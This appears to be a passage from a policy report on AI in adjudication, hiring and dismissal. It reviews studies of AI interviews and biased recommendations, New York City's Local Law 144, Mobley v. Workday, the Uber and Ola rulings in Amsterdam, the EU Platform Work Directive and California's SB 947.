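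The same argument applies to adjudication. Human judges are overworked and make mistakes, and at least two US federal judges had to withdraw or correct orders in 2025 after AI use in their offices introduced errors. McCormack argues that an AI can make people feel heard by checking with each side that it has understood the facts. A 2022 study in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, which Feiner describes, partly supports her. Participants considered hypothetical human judges fairer than AI judges, but preferred a chance to speak before an AI judge to no chance to speak.

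The people who most need cheap legal help are the least able to recognise bad advice. A 2024 study in the *Journal of Legal Analysis* found that legal hallucinations were widespread in four language models, and warned that the risks are highest for people without lawyers. Unlike a company with a legal department, a tenant who must sign her own court papers may have no one to check a chatbot's answer, and she may lose her home if a wrong one makes her miss a deadline. New York legislators have considered making chatbot operators liable for output that amounts to practising law without a licence. This would give operators a reason to prevent errors, but it might also lead them to block simple questions that their chatbots could answer well.

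Paul Grimm, a federal judge for 25 years, doubts that current AI tools can be relied on to explain how they reached a decision. The reasons they give may be fluent but may not describe what produced the result. *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) raises similar concerns about fairness, independence and transparency. McCormack herself would keep criminal cases, and disputes between citizens and the government, in public courts. The parties in those cases often haven't chosen the procedure, and a person must be accountable for using the state's power over them.

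For the rest, consent is a better dividing line than complexity. Two construction companies that agree to an AI-drafted award have accepted its risks, and either could have refused, whereas a customer facing a Garfield claim has not agreed to the use of AI. New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025) notes that Garfield works only for claimants, and Young expects law firms to use it to bring small debt claims "at greater scale".

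If the customer doesn't respond to a claim for a fixed sum, the creditor can usually obtain judgment without a judge considering the merits. The creditor's approval and the solicitor's sample checks may then be the only human oversight. Many of these debts will be genuine, but a customer who never received the letters could have a judgment entered against them over a disputed bill. A solicitor at a firm like Garfield should therefore read each undefended claim before requesting judgment, even if she only samples the reminders.

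## Hiring and dismissal

Job applicants usually have no say in whether an employer uses AI. Employers use it at every stage of hiring, from the job advert to the rejection message, and some also use it to select staff for discipline or dismissal. The newest laws give stronger protection to people who may lose work than to job applicants.

### From the advert to the rejection message

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes a typical hiring process. An employer drafts the advert with AI, applicants write their CVs with chatbots, and another AI system sifts the applications and recommends candidates to a hiring manager. AI can also write interview questions, summarise transcripts and draft messages to candidates, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on recruitment systems.

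| Step | What AI commonly does | What people commonly do |
|---|---|---|
| Advert | Drafts the text | Edit and publish it |
| Screening | Checks answers against fixed requirements, such as a driving licence | Set the requirements, but may never see the applicants who fail |
| Ranking | Compares each CV with the advert and sorts the list | Read from the top |
| Interview | Suggests questions, summarises answers and sometimes holds the first interview | Judge the answers and hold later interviews |
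| Offer | Drafts the letter | Choose the person and agree the terms |
| Rejection | Drafts and sends the messages | Close the vacancy, or approve the messages in a batch |

In hiring, people nearly always make the offers, while software often makes or prepares the rejections. Health insurance rules are the reverse, since they let software approve a treatment but require a clinician to make any refusal. Employers have an obvious reason to leave offers to people, because only an offer commits them to paying a salary.

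ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* cites a report that seven in ten companies use AI in HR and recruitment. The report is by HireVue, which sells such tools. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review, though the other 79% don't necessarily have a person read every application.

### How a low rank works as a rejection

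If a recruiter reads only the 50 top-ranked applications, the ranking has in effect rejected all the other applicants. When she fills the post and closes the vacancy, she sends them all the same message with one click.

The harm a small bias in the scores can do also depends on how far down she reads. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and the software scores them out of 100. The men average 60 and the women 57, perhaps because the software deducts points for gaps in employment. In each group, the scores follow a bell curve, with about two-thirds within 10 points of the average.

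| The recruiter reads | Men read | Women read | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who scores at least 50 | 421 | 379 | 0.90 |
| The top half | 280 | 220 | 0.79 |
| Everyone who scores at least 75 | 33 | 18 | 0.54 |

US regulators have long treated it as a sign of possible discrimination when one group's selection rate, divided by that of the group with the highest rate, is below 0.8. The same ranking software produces a ratio well above 0.8 if the recruiter reads most of the list and far below it if she reads only the top 51 applications. An employer therefore can't judge a ranking tool without knowing how far down the list its recruiters read.

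She could check the ranking by reading a random sample of the low-ranked applications. If she read 50 of the 949 she had skipped and found five people worth interviewing, there would probably be about 95 such people among the 949. The check would take a few hours, and she would have no other way to learn of them.

### An AI interviews and recruiters decide

In the largest experiment on AI in hiring, AI conducted interviews and people made the hiring decisions. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits staff for large American and European clients. Between March and June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines.

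The researchers assigned the 67,056 eligible applications at random. About 60% went to an AI that interviewed applicants by voice, 20% went to human interviewers, and applicants in the other 20% could choose between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. Each AI interview opened with a statement that the interviewer was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision. Applicants then took a standardised test of language and analytical skills. In every group, a recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

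| Out of 1,000 applicants | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 97 | 87 |
| Started the job | 66 | 56 |
| Still employed after a month | 54 | 46 |

In relative terms, applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start and 17% more likely to be employed a month later. Most of the company's recruiters had expected AI interviews to be worse. About 82% of the people who started work were still there a month later, whoever had interviewed them, so the AI group's higher employment after a month came from more applicants starting.

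The AI covered an average of 6.8 topics per interview, compared with 5.5 for the recruiters. Human interviewers also ended far more interviews early because the applicant failed a requirement, such as living close enough to the site. The AI's interviews may therefore have given recruiters more information to judge applicants on, and given some applicants a chance that a busy interviewer would have denied them.

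The recruiters used their own judgment, giving the interview score less weight and the language test more when the AI had held the interview. After adjustment for other differences between applicants, an interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 10.0 percentage points when the recruiters had held the interview themselves and by 7.1 points when the AI had. Relying more on the test was reasonable because its result didn't depend on how well the AI had conducted the interview.

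Review also slowed hiring, because recruiters had to read or listen to conversations they hadn't taken part in. Among successful applicants who had applied remotely, the median time from first contact to the offer decision was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 with a human interviewer. Hiring took 22 days in all instead of 19. An employer under pressure to recover those days could easily tell its recruiters to skim the conversations.

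Recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted, and in the human group they judged their own, so they may have been stricter with people they had spoken to. The AI broke down in 7% of interviews, and another 5% ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to a machine. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study, though the company had no part in the analysis. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, he cautions that voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), the latest version of the paper, adds that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

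When applicants could choose between an AI and a human interviewer, 78% chose the AI. In a Pew survey cited by ITPro, however, two-thirds of Americans didn't want to apply for a job through AI. The results may differ because the applicants were in another country, or because the AI could interview them straight away. Applicants who chose the AI had somewhat lower test scores than those who chose a person, so an employer that offers a choice shouldn't assume the two groups are alike.

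The experiment compared only interviewers. Recruiters made the offers in every group, so the results can't show whether their judgement improved the hiring or merely delayed it. Before the interview stage, the company's software scored remote applicants by how much detail they put in an online form and automatically rejected those below a threshold.

### People who followed biased recommendations

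Wilson and colleagues tested how people choose job candidates when an AI gives them biased recommendations. They recruited 575 people in the United States through an online research platform and got usable data from 528. The participants chose candidates for 16 occupations, half well paid and half poorly paid. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview.

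Two of the five candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four had equally good CVs, and the fifth candidate was unqualified. All five were men, and their names and memberships, such as in a student association, indicated their race. Each participant first chose without AI and then did three more rounds with simulated AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked such CVs.

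Participants chose an odd number of people, so they had to favour one group. The table shows how often white candidates were the majority in the well-paid occupations.

| AI recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Participants who chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
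| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

Participants resisted the AI slightly when its bias was severe. When the bias was moderate, which is the realistic case, their choices matched the AI's almost exactly. The results for poorly paid jobs were similar.

The 90% figure is not the share of jobs or interviews that went to white candidates. With no AI, each qualified candidate had about a 75% chance of an interview, since participants picked three of the four. When the AI was severely biased towards white candidates, a white man's chance rose to about 95%, and the chance for a man of another race fell to about 55%. That chance could hardly have fallen below 50%, because participants who picked both white candidates still had to pick one of the other two or the unqualified candidate. The effect is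 still very large, and a recruiter who could pick only two people might have excluded the non-white candidates completely.

Even participants who called the AI's advice poor followed it. When the AI was severely biased against white candidates, these participants' choices for well-paid jobs still shifted by about 45 percentage points. Hiring experience made no significant difference. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to reduce stereotyped choices by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak support for bias training.

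The study's design may make the participants look more gullible than they were. The qualified candidates were equally good, so following the AI didn't lead to a worse hire, and a sensible person might use a recommendation to break a tie. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment doesn't show that people would choose a worse candidate on its advice. Most participants were also not professional recruiters, and they faced no consequences for a bad choice. The researchers excluded the 15% of original rounds in which participants picked the unqualified candidate, and another 429 because of an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526.

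Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that policies calling for a human in the loop fall short because people can't adequately identify and correct an AI's bias. The experiment supports this claim for close calls between good candidates, which are common in hiring. A participant who sees two white men recommended for one job can't tell bias from merit, because the pattern appears only across many such choices.

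Participants chose evenly in the first round, when they had no recommendations, so a possible remedy is for employers to ask recruiters to record their own choice before the software reveals its ranking. PSG's recruiters had a similar advantage because the test gave them evidence that didn't come from the AI. Neither arrangement helps applicants whose files nobody opens.

### New York City's Local Law 144

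Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The auditor calculates *impact ratios* by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, as in the last column of the table on ranking. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability.

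If a tool only produces scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scored above the median. In the example with 500 men and 500 women, that gives a ratio of 0.79. If a recruiter considers only people who scored at least 75 points, the ratio is 0.54, which the audit would miss.

The bigger gap is in the definition. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion, and the city's rules limit this to three situations:

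- The employer relies solely on the tool's output.
- The output counts for more than any other single criterion.
- The output overrules a conclusion that the employer reached in another way, including a person's judgement.

An employer needs an audit if it gives the score a weight of 40% and two other criteria 30% each, but not if all three count equally. An employer can therefore avoid the law by keeping a recruiter in the process and saying that the score is only one thing she considers. That claim may be sincere but wrong. In the Washington experiment, even participants who said that the recommendations weren't important to their decisions changed their choices by an average of 49 percentage points when the recommendations were severely biased in a way that contradicted common stereotypes.

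Compliance appears to have been low. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The title refers to the fact that outsiders cannot tell why an employer has no published audit. The employer may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its recruiters have enough discretion to take the tool outside the definition.

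The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025 and reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Relying on complaints suits this law badly, because applicants who don't know about the tool can't complain about it.

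Anthropic's terms, Colorado's new law and Europe's AI Act can apply to a ranking tool even when a recruiter makes the final choice. New York's law could do the same if it covered any score that affects which applications a recruiter reads.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, says employers using Workday's software rejected him between 80 and 100 times. One rejection allegedly arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. He argues that its screening tools have a *disparate impact*, meaning they disproportionately harm protected groups even if nobody intended it.

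Workday says that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control of the process. Rita Lin, the federal judge in California, ruled in July 2024 that this defense was not enough to end the case. ITPro reports that she rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but held that the law could treat it as an employer. She reasoned that US discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and that a company becomes an agent if employers delegate part of their traditional hiring work to it, such as rejecting candidates. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination.

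That is the most important thing the case has decided about vendors, but the decision is limited. Judge Lin assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, as judges must at that stage. She didn't find that Workday's software had rejected him or discriminated against anyone. Her ruling means that a vendor whose software did the screening can't escape a lawsuit merely because its customers have the final say. The EU's highest court reached a similar position through different reasoning in the SCHUFA case, where it held that the credit agency's score could itself be the decision.

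In May 2025 the judge provisionally let the age discrimination claim go ahead as a *collective action*, which people must choose to join. According to Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), anyone who had applied through Workday's platform at age 40 or older since 24 September 2020 had until 7 March 2026 to join. More than 15,000 people did.

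In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law, even for applicants who lived and sought jobs outside the state. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that the plaintiffs had alleged that the scores and rejections came from Workday's operations in California. If that reasoning stands, a vendor could be sued under its home state's law for rejections across the country. She also let a claim proceed that the software uses proxies for disability, such as employment gaps, and dismissed one about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

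The dispute has now moved to whether applicants can sue as a group. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed certification of nationwide classes and asked the judge to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says the case concerns three features that two different companies built:

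- Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting.
- Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy.
- Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider.

More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and each decides whether to turn on its AI tools and how to configure them. Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored the members of the age-discrimination collective action.

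These are serious objections to a class that could include millions of people, because a tool that one employer had switched off can't have harmed that employer's applicants. But applicants rarely know whether software scored them, since nobody had to tell them. If the judge agrees with Workday, they may have to sue one at a time, which would make a pattern of bias much harder to prove.

### Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

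Dismissal by software first became a legal issue for app-based drivers. When a company such as Uber "deactivates" a driver's account, the driver can no longer work through its app. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases brought by drivers against Uber and the Indian ride company Ola, whose European operations were based in the Netherlands.

One case concerned drivers in Britain and Portugal whom Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software had flagged suspicious patterns and a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed each case. A lower court accepted this as human involvement in 2021, but the appeal court disagreed for some of the decisions. Uber had not shown what the reviewers contributed, and they had not spoken to the drivers before deactivating them. The court concluded that the reviewers' role was little more than symbolic, so Article 22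 of the GDPR applied.

Uber therefore had to explain the reasoning behind those decisions to the drivers, and the court ruled that trade secrets didn't justify withholding everything. Later in 2023, a lower court found that Uber still hadn't given two drivers a proper explanation and ordered it to pay €584,000.

The Ola case dealt with decisions short of dismissal. Ola's software gave drivers a fraud probability score and an earnings profile, which could affect the work they received. The court treated both as automated decisions too. A driver who gets fewer rides because of a score may lose as much income as one who is suspended for a week, and is less likely to find out why.

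The rulings usefully put the burden of proof on Uber, since a driver can't know what its reviewers in Kraków did. Uber could have produced the reviewers' notes and records of how long they spent and when they disagreed with the software. A company that expects to defend its dismissals should keep such records from the start.

### A person must decide: the Platform Work Directive

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive goes further than a right to an explanation by requiring a person to make certain decisions. It covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as ride and delivery services. Under Article 10, any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract "shall be taken by a human being". The same applies to any other decision that harms the worker equally. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 10 has no exception for decisions that are necessary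 for a contract or based on the worker's consent. It covers self-employed workers as well as employees.

The platform must also give the worker written reasons no later than the day such a decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it no longer can, pay compensation.

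Software can still flag a driver for fraud and recommend ending his contract, but the directive reserves the dismissal decision for a person. It doesn't specify what that person must read first, so a platform could try to comply with a team like Uber's. However, the staff who oversee the software must have the competence, training and authority to override it, and the directive protects them from dismissal or other punishment for doing so. A reviewer who fears for her job will rarely disagree with the software. Families suing UnitedHealth allege that its employees faced this pressure.

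Requiring human approval is harder when a quick suspension would protect someone else. If a passenger reports an assault at 2 a.m., the platform can't let software suspend the driver and have a manager review the decision in the morning, so it needs someone on duty. For most cases the burden is small. If a platform with 100,000 drivers flagged 1% of them each month and spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take about 167 hours a month, or roughly one full-time employee. Spending five minutes on each of 1,000 applicants would take 83 hours for a single vacancy, which helps explain why lawmakers find it easier to require a person for dismissals than for rejections.

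Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A private company's duties normally come from that national law, so drivers in a country that missed the deadline may have to wait, or rely on the GDPR in the meantime.

### California's "No Robo Bosses" Act

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 7, would have required employers to tell workers about automated systems used for hiring, promotion, discipline and termination. It would also have required a person to review any discipline or termination decision made primarily by software, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. Business groups objected that the bill treated independent contractors like employees.

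Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He complained that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). He also thought the state's new privacy regulations already covered part of the problem and wanted to see how they worked.

On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower version, Senate Bill 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, an employer may not "rely solely" on an automated decision system (ADS) to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision. That person must use the data "collected or used to produce the ADS output" or other relevant supporting information, such as personnel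 files, supervisors' evaluations, the employee's work and interviews with witnesses.

If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer can't use it for the decision. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and identifies an employee as chronically absent. If the reviewer checks the employee's file and finds that she was on protected leave, the reviewer must discard the result.

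The employer must also tell the employee in a separate written notice that it relied primarily on software, that a person corroborated the output, and whom to contact. The employee can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. The state labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the law, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*.

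California defines the systems more broadly than New York City does. The output must be "used to assist or replace human discretionary decisionmaking" and materially affect people, whereas New York's tools must *substantially* assist or replace it. Productivity scores, attendance analysis and customer ratings could all count under California's definition. A system can be covered even if a manager makes the final decision, but the employer can try to avoid the law's duties by claiming that the manager didn't rely *primarily* on the score. The courts will have to decide what "primarily" means because the law doesn't define it.

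National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* lists what lawmakers dropped from the vetoed bill: coverage of hiring, promotions, evaluations, job assignments and independent contractors, and the requirement that employers give notice before using a system. SB 947 therefore does not protect an Uber driver in Los Angeles who works as a contractor, whereas under the EU directive a person should decide whether to suspend a driver in Paris. Rejected applicants in California must rely on the privacy regulations and discrimination law.

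Newsom signed two related laws the same day, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. Assembly Bill 1883 bans employers from using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems, with an exception for safety. It also restricts using facial recognition to make inferences for firing or discipline, according to National Law Review's *California Signs Landmark New AI Workplace Laws on Termination, Layoffs and Surveillance*. Senate Bill 951 requires employers that replace workers with AI on a large scale to say so in the layoff notice and identify the jobs and technology involved, but it doesn't require a person to justify each layoff.

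The weakest part of SB 947 may be that it lets a reviewer corroborate a dismissal with either the same data that the software used or other information. Suppose a warehouse scanner loses its connection for two hours a day, and the software concludes that the worker holding it is idle. A reviewer who opens the scanner's log will see the same two empty hours and confirm the result. She would spend longer than the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on an insurance refusal, but she would still be wrong. The worker could have told her about the scanner, but the law doesn't require her to ask. The Amsterdam court counted it against Uber that its reviewers hadn't spoken to the drivers.
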